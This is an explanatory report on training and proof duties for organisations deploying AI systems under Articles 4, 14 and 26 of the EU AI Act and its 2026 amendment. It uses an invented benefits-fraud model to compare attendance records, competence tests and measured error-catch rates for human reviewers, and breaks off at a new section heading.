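# AI literacy and oversight-training duties for organisations that deploy AI systems: proof of training or proof that it works

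## What the training duties are for, and four kinds of proof

AI literacy and oversight-training duties require organisations that use AI systems to train the people who operate those systems or check their decisions. The best-known ones are in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 4, as rewritten by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires organisations that develop or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Article 26 (European Commission, *Article 26*) requires organisations that use the riskier kinds of system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal institutions to give employees "adequate"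 training, and more of it as the possible harm from a system grows.

An organisation under such a duty may have to prove that it complied. It could produce a record of who was trained and when, test scores, or figures on how many of the system's mistakes its staff caught. People disagree about which of these count as proof under a rule, and which should.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI systems in an informed way and recognise their opportunities, risks and possible harms. It defines a provider as an organisation or person that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. For example, a software company that sells a fraud-detection model is a provider,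 and the public agency that runs the model on its claimants is a deployer. The training duties discussed here fall mostly on deployers, because they employ the people who work with the system.

A high-risk system belongs to a category for which the AI Act sets stricter duties. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), a system can qualify as a regulated product or a safety component of one, or by serving a use on a list that includes education, credit scoring and public services. The paper cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Article 26 covers only high-risk systems, and its duties do not yet bind deployers for the listed uses. The 2026 amendments postponed those duties by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes.

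### Why a person reviews the decisions, and why that person needs training

A system that sorts benefit claims or job applications will sometimes get one wrong, and the person affected may not know that a machine was involved. The usual remedy is to have a person review the output before it takes effect. In this report, a reviewer is someone the deployer assigns to check, approve, correct or override what the system decides or recommends. Human oversight is the wider arrangement that lets reviewers monitor the system and intervene in it. According to *Recital 73* in the AI Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its purpose includes making sure that people use high-risk systems "as intended" and address their impacts.

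The remedy works only if the reviewer disagrees with the system when the system is wrong, and people do not do this reliably. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it to be wrong. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) on why human oversight fails, argues that when a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The reviewer's job is also hard in itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does a task better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the task well. Vigilance also tends to decline over time where obvious failures are rare.

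Lawmakers who rely on a human reviewer also require training. The EDPS recommends that it cover how the system works, its limits, examples of its past failures and how to respond to them, how to reject an output, and the purpose of the review, including which kind of mistake does most harm to the people affected. This goes well beyond general familiarity with AI. Cabral (2025), writing about the original 2024 text of the EU AI Act, expected Article 4 to require less literacy than a human overseer needs.

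Training can give reviewers knowledge, but lack of knowledge is only one reason errors get through. Laux and Ruschemeier list others from the psychological literature, including tiredness, workload, interface design, and whether anyone holds the reviewer accountable for the outcome. The EDPS describes two public programmes where such factors mattered. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support, and employment advisers had the authority to change the result. The advisers lacked training, but they also had too much work and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Better training would have fixed part of this. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income and issued debt notices. Many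 employees passed notices on without proper review because management rewarded volume. According to the EDPS, these employees had both the power and the understanding to intervene, so it is hard to see what more training would have added.

### Obligations of means and obligations of result

An old distinction from French contract law separates a duty to make an effort from a duty to achieve a result. Fontaine (1992), in *Content and Performance*, illustrates it with a carrier and a physician. The carrier promises to deliver the goods in good condition, at the agreed time and place. This is an obligation of result, and a carrier who fails to deliver has broken it unless an excuse such as force majeure applies. The physician promises attention and technical competence, but not a cure. This is an obligation of means, which the physician may have met even if the patient dies.

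The distinction also affects who has to prove what. Under an obligation of result, a party that fails to deliver the result is presumed to be at fault and must prove an excuse. Under an obligation of means, in the classical scheme, the other party has to prove a lack of diligence. Fontaine adds that the two types are reference models with many variations between them, and that some legal systems, including those of Germany and the common law countries, never adopted the distinction.

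EU data protection law contains one of these variations. Hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's revenue agency and published data on millions of people, some of whom sued. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 191/23* (2023), judges cannot infer from the breach alone that the agency's security measures were inappropriate, but the agency must prove that they were appropriate. This looks like an obligation of means with the burden of proof reversed. EU law can be stricter. An article on Mondaq contrasts the ruling with the Court's Kočner decision of March 2024, which it describes as closer to an obligation of result for data security under the rules governing Europol, the EU's police agency.

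Neither case concerned training, so they serve only as analogies, but they help to sort the possible duties. A duty to run a suitable course is one of means. A duty to ensure that reviewers catch nine in ten of a system's errors would be one of result. A duty to assign competent reviewers falls in between. It is a duty of result for the reviewers' competence, which they must actually have, but only of means for their decisions, since competent people may still miss things. If the deployer bears the burden of proof, as the Bulgarian agency did, it needs a file of evidence even under a duty of means.

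### What a deployer could put on file

Such a file might hold four kinds of proof, listed here from weakest to strongest as evidence that the oversight works: a record that the deployer offered training, a completion record, a competence assessment, and performance evidence. An invented example, which later sections also use, shows how they differ.

Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that looks for signs of fraud. Every week the model flags 1,000 claims, and 40 caseworkers review 25 flags each. The agency suspends the payment if the caseworker approves the flag and continues it if the caseworker overturns the flag. Of the 1,000 flags, 200 are wrong and the claimants are honest, though the agency does not know this. The caseworkers approve 950 flags and overturn 50. Of the overturned flags, 40 were wrong and 10 were right. The caseworkers therefore catch one wrong flag in five, and 160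 honest claimants have their payments suspended each week. Under the AI Act, such a system would most likely count as high-risk.

The thinnest of the four files holds a training policy, a set of slides, an invitation to all 40 caseworkers and perhaps an invoice from the training company. An inspector could see from the slides if the training didn't suit the job, for example if people who review fraud flags were taught to write chatbot prompts. But the file does not show who attended. Some organisations have even less. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, teams asked about their oversight arrangements point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

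A completion record adds the names of the people who took the training. The agency exports 40 rows from its learning software, each with a caseworker, a course title, a date and a duration of 90 minutes. In its guidance page *AI literacy*, the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, advises keeping a similar record of the type of measure, its content and duration, and the people who took part. It also advises organisations to evaluate whether the measures met their objectives, which requires more than a completion record. With the 40 rows, the agency can prove that every reviewer took the course, but not that they paid attention, because a caseworker who left the video running in another window would have the same entry.

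For a competence assessment, the agency gives each caseworker a 20-question test after the course, then ten practice files, some with wrong flags, and keeps the scores. Suppose all 40 caseworkers pass, two of them on the second attempt. The agency can now show that its caseworkers know what the model does and can spot a wrong flag when they are looking for one. This is evidence of ability, but it comes from a test in a quiet room, where the caseworkers knew that some flags were wrong and nobody was counting how many files they closed.

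After training, the caseworkers return to a weekly target. Approving a flag takes one click, while overturning it takes a written justification and a team leader's signature. Most flags are right, so approving is usually correct, and a caseworker who wrongly approves one seldom hears about it. Poland and Robodebt make this scenario plausible. Under these conditions, 40 caseworkers with completion records, and even good test scores, can go on approving four out of every five wrong flags.

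To find that out, the agency needs performance evidence, which measures how well reviewers catch errors in actual or realistic work. One method is to plant errors, as airport security already does. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts fictional threat items into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and afterwards shows screeners whether they found them. The agency could take old claims in which a full investigation cleared the claimant and put them back in the queue with the original flag attached and no real payment affected. If it planted five per caseworker over three months, 200 in all, and the caseworkers caught 44, the catch rate would be 22%, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way. Experienced investigators could also re-examine a sample of closed cases. This uses real decisions, but by then the agency has already suspended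 the payments.

The agency can more easily get a figure from its logs, which show that caseworkers agree with the model 95% of the time, but this figure is misleading. An external audit found the same rate among police officers using VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS comments that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about independent judgment. The agreement rate alone cannot settle those doubts, because one also has to know which flags were wrong. If 95% of the fraud model's flags were correct, perfect reviewers would agree with it 95% of the time. But only 80% are correct, so 95% agreement means that caseworkers let most of the errors through.

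For many decisions, the right answer is hard to establish. A later investigation can usually determine whether a claimant committed fraud, but it is harder to determine whether a shortlist of job candidates was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier show that a provider, a deployer and a court may each judge fairness by a different standard. They also note that a single decision will rarely be enough to demonstrate automation bias. Evidence about individual caseworkers in the example is similarly limited. Someone who caught one planted error out of five might have a true catch rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%, so the agency has decent evidence about its 40 reviewers as a group but very little about any one of them. The agency must also count the correct flags that caseworkers overturn, since a caseworker who rejected every flag would catch every planted error but also overturn every correct flag.

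The weaker records are still useful when an organisation has performance evidence. The agency can tell from a 22% catch rate that its oversight is failing, but not whether the course, the weekly target or the signature rule is to blame. And if a rule requires attendance, a 90% catch rate would not prove that anyone had attended a course.

### Three views of what the law should ask for

On one view, a deployer has done enough when it takes suitable measures and records them. Supporters of this view can point out that organisations differ widely in size and in what they use AI for, and that no employer can guarantee what employees learn. They see the training duty as a duty of means, which the 40 rows and a sensible syllabus together satisfy.

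A stricter view is that the deployer must show that its reviewers are competent, at least where the stakes are high. Attendance is too weak a sign of ability when a mistake can leave someone without an income. The agency would then have to present its test results, and the content of the test would matter as much as the pass rate.

The most demanding view is that the deployer must show that the oversight itself works. Laux and Ruschemeier, who supply much of the reasoning for this view, argue that the AI Act's requirement of "effective" oversight for high-risk systems becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether measures against automation bias achieve their aim. Their argument is mainly about whether reviewers become aware of the bias, which is a less demanding test than measuring how many errors they catch. They also concede that lawmakers will be reluctant to require experimental tests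 for every high-risk system because of the cost. On this third view, the benefits agency fails however good its training records are, because its reviewers miss 160 wrong suspensions a week.

Someone can hold different views about different rules. They might think a record of measures is enough for office staff who draft letters with a chatbot, but still want a catch rate for the people who decide whose benefits to stop.

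## The view that taking and recording measures is enough: Article 4 of the EU AI Act

People who think a deployer need only take suitable measures and record them can cite the current Article 4 of the AI Act. The article applies to nearly every organisation in the EU that uses AI at work, and since 27 July 2026 it has expressly excluded any duty to bring individual employees up to a given level of AI literacy. The 2024 wording was stricter, though how much stricter depends mostly on how one reads the phrase "to their best extent".

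### The two versions phrase by phrase

*Article 4 AI literacy*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the original text of Article 4, which began to apply in February 2025. The new text comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU regulation that amends the Act.

| | 2024 text | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | Unchanged |
| What they must do | "take measures to ensure" | "take measures to support the development of" |
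| How hard they must try | "to their best extent" | No equivalent |
| How much staff must know | "a sufficient level of AI literacy" | No level, and no duty to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |
| Whose literacy counts | Staff, and others who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf | Unchanged |
| What to take into account | Technical knowledge, experience, education and training; the context of use; the people on whom the organisation will use the system | Unchanged |
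| What public bodies must do | Nothing in this article | The Commission and member states must support employers, and the AI Board must adopt recommendations |

In the 2024 text, the words "ensure" and "sufficient" meant that employers had to aim for their staff to know enough, presumably for the systems they worked with, though the article did not say how much that was. The words "to their best extent" softened this target. The law firm Crowell & Moring read them as adding proportionality to a threshold that otherwise looked high. An employer that had made a serious effort could argue that it had complied even if its staff still did not know enough.

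The new text requires employers to help their staff's knowledge grow, but sets no level it must reach. The added sentence about guarantees rules out the argument that the text still implies a minimum level, at least for individuals. It is less clear whether it also rules out a minimum for a whole workforce. Suppose 35 of the benefits agency's 40 caseworkers fail the test at the end of their course. The agency has broken no guarantee, because it never owed one for any individual caseworker. An inspector could still ask whether a course that nearly everybody fails supports anybody's development.

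Under the old text, an employer whose staff already knew enough arguably had nothing left to do. The new text removes that target. Read literally, it creates a duty that never ends, because there is always more literacy to develop. In practice, employers must still take existing knowledge into account, so they probably need to do very little for a team of machine-learning engineers under either version.

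### Who falls under the duty, and what they must weigh

The duty applies whatever the system's level of risk. Cabral notes that Article 4 is among the Act's general provisions, separate from its risk classes, and expected this to make its scope hard to interpret. Small organisations are not exempt. Clemens (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 4*, explains to freelancers that someone who drafts a client proposal with an AI assistant is a deployer, even if they have no staff. The Act can also apply to an organisation outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output.

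Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the amended Act, lists the main exclusions. Besides private use, the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes most open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules.

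A covered organisation's duty extends beyond its employees. The European Commission's *AI Literacy – Questions & Answers* (2025) gives contractors, service providers and even clients as examples of the "other persons" in Article 4. The duty does not extend to the people affected by the system, although the Act's definition of AI literacy mentions them. Article 4 therefore does not require the benefits agency to teach its claimants anything, but the agency must consider them when it decides what its caseworkers need.

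The listed factors suggest a fairly specific course for the agency. The caseworkers probably know benefits law well and statistics less well. They use the model to decide whether to suspend a payment, and some claimants will have little other income. The course would therefore explain which kinds of claim the model tends to flag wrongly and how a wrong suspension affects a household.

### How the duty lost its level

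The softer text is a compromise, because the Commission originally wanted to remove the duty from companies altogether. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) dates that proposal to 19 November 2025. In its explanation, which the Bundestag has published in German, the Commission proposed that it and the member states should promote AI literacy, instead of having "unspecific" duties enforced on providers and deployers. A company that ignored the encouragement would have broken no rule unless it also breached a separate training duty, such as the one for high-risk systems.

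In February 2026, the Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws, was still considering a version of this proposal. According to the draft preamble, a general duty was ineffective because no single solution suited all providers and deployers. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects written comments on the whole draft from 21 governments, about a dozen of which addressed AI literacy.

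Germany criticised the existing duty most clearly, saying it had caused "too many uncertainties among businesses". It wanted the preamble to stress the importance of AI literacy and restate management's general responsibility for choosing and deploying staff. It also asked for practical guidelines and free online courses. Spain had no objection to the draft.

Slovenia objected most strongly. It agreed that governments should encourage training but did not want encouragement to replace binding obligations, and its suggested wording restored the 2024 duty for all AI systems. It argued that people who work with AI need basic knowledge of how it works, its limits and how it can affect human rights. Estonia also opposed moving the responsibility away from companies, and suggested that governments help them meet the duty, especially smaller ones. Belgium insisted on shared responsibility. Austria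 focused on high-risk systems and wanted to keep the old article's list of factors for them.

Other governments were more concerned with how encouragement would work. Poland thought incentives aimed at companies would not be enough, and asked the Commission for common guidelines, training materials and money, especially for small firms and public administration. Portugal feared standards would diverge between countries and wanted the Commission to specify minimum elements. It also complained that the draft was unclear about supervision. Sweden wanted the text to make clear that governments would use existing resources.

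Among the governments that commented on the article, only Slovakia recommended "clear, measurable and verifiable objectives", and it wanted them to be non-binding. So even Slovakia did not propose requiring employers to prove what their staff had learned. The governments that defended the duty mainly defended the principle that companies should bear it.

Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026. A compromise with the Council later replaced them, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The compromise kept a duty on companies, as Slovenia and Estonia had wanted, but dropped the phrase "sufficient level", which had caused much of the uncertainty. Estonia's idea of government support became a separate paragraph. The Council promised in a letter of 13 May to approve the agreed text, and Parliament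 adopted it on 16 June. It took effect on 27 July, days before national authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4.

The official reasons changed along with the text. In the final preamble, lawmakers object to "stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy", which they consider unsuitable for some organisations, rather than to a general duty as before. They also refer to data on the burden for smaller enterprises but give no figures. They add that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not there are obligations and sanctions. This is a reasonable hope, but it fits poorly with the decision to keep an obligation. The German learning platform KI-Campus welcomed the outcome as a pragmatic recalibration.

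### What the authorities accept as compliance

In its 2025 answers about the old, stricter text, the Commission already expected little proof. Employers did not need a certificate and could keep an internal record of training or other guidance. The Commission also said that Article 4 did not oblige employers to measure what employees knew, though they should still ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

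It is hard to see how an employer could be sure that staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy without measuring anything. The Commission seems to have thought employers could infer it from people's backgrounds and the content of the training. It said, for example, that people with a degree or experience in AI development would normally count as literate without further action, depending on the tool and their qualifications. This may be good enough for a software team, but it works less well for caseworkers who come to AI from another profession, because an employer can tell little from their backgrounds about whether they understood the course.

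The Commission was more demanding about content. At a minimum, an organisation should give its people a general understanding of AI, consider whether it is a provider or a deployer and what risks its systems pose, and build its measures on that analysis. Asking staff to read the instructions for use would often not be enough. Even a company whose employees only use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts should tell them about specific risks such as hallucination, where the system makes things up. People who review an AI system's output need skills suited to that particular system. On this reading, the benefits agency could not rely on a general briefing about chatbots, even without the stricter rules for high-risk systems.

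The Commission updated these answers on 27 July 2026, the day the new text took effect. According to Clemens, the updated answers are still that training is not mandatory, no certificate is necessary and an internal record is enough. Clemens does not mention the answer about measuring knowledge. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a copy that includes it, but that copy still refers to a "sufficient level", which is wording from the old law, so it is unclear whether the Commission kept the answer in July. A reversal would be surprising, since lawmakers had just weakened the duty that the answer interprets.

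The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, has adapted its own guidance to the new text and recommends three steps:

1. Identify needs. The organisation works out who develops, operates or uses AI systems, which systems they are, what people use them for, and what the risks and opportunities are.
2. Design measures. It takes account of its role, its people's training and experience, and the context of use, and it sets goals and responsibilities.
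3. Keep records, evaluate and update. It documents the measures, checks regularly whether they met their objectives, and offers refresher training when systems or uses change.

Bundesnetzagentur officials suggest, but do not require, that training start with a basic understanding of data and AI, then cover the organisation's own systems and their risks, and then turn to particular roles. Employers may choose their own formats as long as their decisions are "plausible and understandable", and they don't need outside certification or an AI officer. The regulator recommends keeping good records so that organisations can prove compliance "at any time".

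The evaluation step comes closest to checking whether training worked, but how much it checks depends on the goals the organisation sets itself, and the regulator's advice allows both demanding and easy ones. If the benefits agency wants caseworkers to be able to recognise the most common causes of a wrong flag, it will need something like a test. If it only wants every caseworker to finish the course by June, 40 completion records from the learning software will be enough.

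Common objectives at EU level could narrow this gap. Article 4(3) now requires the AI Board, where member states coordinate their application of the Act, to adopt recommendations that include such objectives. The Board does not appear to have done so yet, although it has met at least twice since the amendment. The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) lists policy developments, enforcement, the next steps in applying the Act and a cybersecurity plan as the main topics of the 17 September meeting. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) summarises the 18 November meeting as a discussion of the latest developments in AI technology and policy. Neither summary mentions AI literacy, though a decision could be missing from such short summaries.

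The recommendations, once issued, may do little to settle what employers have to prove. Their purpose under Article 4(3) is to help the Commission and the member states promote AI literacy, and the preamble describes the objectives as ones those public bodies should meet. A national regulator could use them to assess companies, but Article 4 does not require it to. The February draft described the objectives as "non-binding". The final text omits that word, but a recommendation would not normally be binding anyway.

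### The case for stopping at a record

The best reason for a duty of this kind is that people need to know very different things. A copywriter should know that a chatbot can invent a quotation. A caseworker should know when a fraud flag is likely to be wrong, and an engineer may already know both but know little about the legal consequences. If the law set one level for all three, it would be too high for some and too low for others. The 2024 text avoided this problem by specifying only a "sufficient" level, but employers then had to guess what that meant. Clemens says that a training industry formed around this uncertainty.

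Small firms would also find strict proof harder to produce. Most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and most of those are small or very small. For a freelancer, Clemens recommends a one-page note on which AI tools they use, for what, and with which risks and precautions. He allows 30 minutes for writing it, and adds a training record of perhaps half a page a year. If the law required a validated test, the freelancer would have to find one, pay for it and sit it, only to show themselves that they understood their own tools. This argument is weaker against simple tests in larger organisations. Once the benefits agency has paid for a course and 90 minutes of 40 people's time, adding 20 questions at the end costs little more.

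It is also unclear which test organisations should use. In 2025 someone asked the Commission's AI Office whether it would publish a rubric for checking compliance with the AI literacy duty. The office pointed to its collection of company practices and promised more examples, but did not promise a rubric. It had also warned that copying a practice from the collection would not create a presumption of compliance. The think tank interface has proposed a framework with several tiers, in which people who operate or oversee high-risk systems would need a documented competence assessment, reviewed at least once a year or when the system changes. Without a common standard, an 80% pass rate at one company is hard to compare with an 80% pass rate at another, and there is little evidence that any particular programme works.

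Finally, no employer can guarantee what someone learns. Employees forget things, stop paying attention, or misunderstand a course that others found clear. An obligation of result would hold the employer responsible for something that depends partly on the employee, much as if a physician had to promise a cure. This is a good argument against requiring a guarantee but a weaker one against testing, because employers control who does which job. The agency can keep a caseworker who does not understand the fraud model from reviewing its flags. Such a restriction would be heavy-handed for a copywriter using a chatbot, but it seems fairly ordinary for someone who can stop a family's income.

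### Whether an untested course is enough

The obvious objection to this view is that an employer could meet the duty with a course that teaches nobody anything. If the benefits agency's 90-minute course covered the right topics, it would be hard to show a breach of Article 4 even if no caseworker had paid attention. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, makes the related complaint that provisions like Article 4 generally lead to measures that end in a certificate, which organisations can then present during bureaucratic checks. It would prefer continuous, flexible learning that starts from people's professions, instead of separate courses on AI.

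The foundation's point can support either side. If legal duties lead organisations to train staff just to collect certificates, a compulsory test might become one more certificate to collect, with questions that everybody passes. But a completion record is even easier to produce than a test result, so the same worry applies to a duty that organisations can satisfy with records.

Defenders of Article 4 can reply that the measures must still suit the people and the context. This requirement survived the amendment unchanged and excludes some bad training. An inspector could reject a course on the wrong subject, and could also object if the agency gave its caseworkers and data scientists the same introduction or left out what happens to claimants who are wrongly flagged. An employer that had never analysed its training needs would struggle to explain why it chose one course over another.

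The reply is right about the content of training but does not address its effect. Two courses can have the same syllabus and suit the same staff but leave them with very different levels of understanding, for instance because one is a lecture and the other makes people practise on real flags. Checking for suitability will catch a course on the wrong subject but will usually miss one that covers the right subject and fails to teach it. The evaluation that the German regulator recommends could reveal the difference if the organisation set a goal about what staff can do, but an employer that did not want to find out could set an easier goal.

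The harm from ineffective training depends on the work. If a copywriter learns nothing from a course about hallucinations, the likely result is an embarrassing advertisement, which the client may notice, whereas caseworkers who learn nothing can cause honest people to lose their benefits. Accepting records is therefore much easier to defend with Article 4 as a minimum for everyone than if it were the only rule. Reviewers of high-risk systems are also subject to a separate competence requirement in Article 26.

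### Which proof Article 4 demanded, and which it demands now

Clemens overstates the change by repeating that the amendment turned a duty of results into a duty of means. The old duty was already closer to one of means, because employers had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy only "to their best extent". The Commission, in its list of questions, called these words "best effort provisions". But employers still had to aim for that level, so their proof had to include some ground for believing that their people knew enough.

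Under the 2024 text, an invitation to a course would have been weak proof if nobody could show who attended. On the Commission's reading, a completion record and an explanation of why the course suited the attendees' backgrounds would normally have been enough. A competence assessment was never compulsory, but it was the most direct way to show a sufficient level of AI literacy. A cautious employer had good reason to run one, because the Commission's answers did not bind the courts and a judge might have interpreted "sufficient" more strictly.

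That reason has largely gone. Article 4 now requires a record of suitable measures, with enough explanation to show why they suit the staff and the systems. It may not strictly require a completion record, because an employer could argue that a well-designed voluntary course is itself a measure that supports learning. That argument would be risky if hardly anyone had attended, and an employer without a list of participants would also find it hard to explain whose development it had supported. A completion record is therefore the practical standard for most organisations, even though the article does not mention one.

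Article 4 requires neither test scores nor planted errors. The benefits agency would satisfy it with 40 completed courses, a syllabus about fraud flags and a short note on why it chose them. If it also measured how often its caseworkers caught wrong flags and found that they missed four in five, that result alone would not put it in breach. But the agency would then find it harder to argue that repeating the same course next year was a suitable measure.

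## The view that reviewers must be shown to be competent: high-risk systems and data protection law

The AI Act contains a stricter rule than Article 4 for people who review the output of high-risk systems. Article 26(2), in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This wording is a starting point for the view that deployers should have to show that their reviewers are competent, and not only that they took a course. Data protection law also supports this view and already applies, whereas Article 26(2) will not bind any deployer before December 2027.

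### Competence as a separate condition from training

Article 4 requires employers to take measures. Article 26(2) limits whom they may choose for a particular job, so a deployer can breach it by choosing the wrong people, however good their training was. Suppose again that 35 of the benefits agency's 40 caseworkers fail the test at the end of their training. Article 4 did not require the agency to bring any of them to a particular level of literacy, but under Article 26(2) it would struggle to justify sending those 35 straight back to reviewing fraud flags.

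If training were enough to make a person competent, the word "competence" would be redundant, and lawyers usually avoid readings that make a word redundant. So on the natural reading, a completion record proves that a reviewer was trained, but not that she meets the other conditions, including competence. Competence does not replace training either. An agency must still train a fraud investigator with twenty years' experience before she reviews the model's flags, even if she is more competent than all her colleagues.

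The preamble is less clear. Recital 91, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, describes reviewers as having "the necessary competence, in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority". This could mean that training and authority are parts of competence, in which case a trained caseworker with the power to overturn flags would meet most of the requirement. A deployer with only completion records would no doubt argue for this reading. Alternatively, the words about AI literacy could be an aside, and competence, training and authority could be separate requirements, as they are in Article 26(2). The second reading fits the article better, and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

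Recital 91 also contains the phrase "adequate level", which has become more important since lawmakers removed "sufficient level" from Article 4. VDE, a German technical association, reads "competence" in Article 26(2) as competence under Article 4. That reading made sense under the 2024 text, but it now leads to an odd result, because Article 4 no longer sets a level for the reviewer to reach. It seems more sensible to conclude that reviewers of high-risk systems still need to reach a level, although staff in general no longer do. This conclusion relies partly on lawmakers' silence, and they may not have thought about Article 26(2) when they rewrote Article 4.

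Authority and support matter too. A caseworker who needs a team leader's signature to overturn a flag has only partial authority to do so. The article does not define support, but it plausibly includes enough time to read the file and someone to ask. The agency might therefore still fall short because of its weekly target and signature rule, even if all 40 caseworkers passed a demanding test.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

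Article 26(2) does not say what competence consists of. The best clue is Article 14(4), which applies to providers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that reviewers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. For the fraud model, they might look like this:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. A caseworker knows which kinds of claim the model often flags wrongly, and notices if the number of flags suddenly doubles.
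- Remain aware of automation bias. She keeps in mind, on the twenty-fifth flag of the week as on the first, that she is inclined to agree with the model.
- Interpret the output correctly. She knows whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of fraud or only a high place in a ranking.
- Decide not to use the system, or override what it recommends. She can continue a payment that the model wanted to stop.
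- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

The last two depend heavily on whether the provider has built the controls and the deployer lets people use them. Understanding and interpretation are easier to test, and the agency could write questions about both in an afternoon. Awareness of automation bias is harder to test, because a caseworker can define the term correctly and still approve 25 flags the next day without opening a file. Article 14 requires providers to help reviewers "remain" aware, so learning a definition once for a test seems insufficient.

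Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is also the only psychological bias that the Act names. They found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. The fullest explanation was in an opinion of the European Parliament, which cited experiments and argued that overcoming automation bias required meaningful oversight based on appropriate training, along with safety by design and other safeguards. The final preamble contains nothing as explicit, so a reader of the Act has to connect automation bias with training by reading Articles 14 and 26 together.

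### Provider's duties and deployer's duties

Austria's regulator RTR says in its guidance on *Deployer obligations* that providers are responsible for the basic oversight tools and deployers for assigning people who can use them. This division follows the EU's approach to product safety, which focuses on the manufacturer.

The division of duties between provider and deployer is poorly suited to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the bias occurs among the people the deployer assigns, yet only the provider has an express duty to enable awareness of it. The company that sells the fraud model can put a warning in the manual and on the screen, but only the agency can change its weekly target, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias. The agency still has some responsibility, because someone who approves whatever the model recommends hardly has the "necessary competence"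 that Article 26 requires.

The instructions for use could narrow this gap. Under Article 14(3), providers can identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and under Article 26(1), deployers must take steps to use the system according to its instructions. If the software company's instructions called for caseworkers to pass a test on 20 practice flags first, the agency would need a good reason to skip it. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so the agency could probably choose who ran the test and when. Such a test might help a provider argue that its product can be overseen effectively, but it also makes more work for buyers.

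Two further duties in Article 26 come close to checking reviewers. Deployers must monitor how the system operates and keep the logs it generates, if they control those logs, for at least six months. If the fraud model's logs record overrides, the agency will have half a year of evidence about its caseworkers' decisions. But the monitoring duty concerns the system, and Article 26 does not expressly require the agency to use the logs to check how well the caseworkers perform.

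### A second reviewer for biometric identification

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match a face in a crowd to a name. Article 14(5) generally forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so the exception covers many of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

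Here, lawmakers responded to a greater risk by requiring a second person, without saying how either person should prove their competence. A second person is a poor substitute for skill. The benefits agency's caseworkers each catch one wrong flag in five. If two of them checked every flag independently, and the agency suspended a payment only when both approved, they would catch 36% of wrong flags (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Two reviewers who each caught four in five would catch 96%. In practice, the gain from a second reviewer would often be smaller, because two people with the same training and weekly target tend to miss the same things.

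### What the 2026 amendment delayed and what it left alone

The European Union's 2026 amendment changed when Articles 14 and 26 apply, but not their wording. The rules for listed uses such as hiring, credit and benefits start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before the relevant date, the rules generally apply only once its design changes significantly. A company that bought a tool for screening job applicants in 2026 and never significantly changed its design could keep using it without ever having to meet Article 26(2). Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the benefits agency, which already uses its fraud model, could have until then unless the model's design changes significantly after December 2027.

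One official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. These standards give providers a recognised way to show that they comply. They could also define competence, but the amendment's preamble describes them as solutions for providers, and deployers have to choose the reviewers. The standards could still cover deployers, because the amendment requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply jointly with product safety law and the Act's high-risk rules, including the part that contains Article 26. Article 26 is also among the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. That would help keep training content up to date, but the agency could not work out from a reference to research alone what score a caseworker needs.

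### Staff who approve the actions of AI agents

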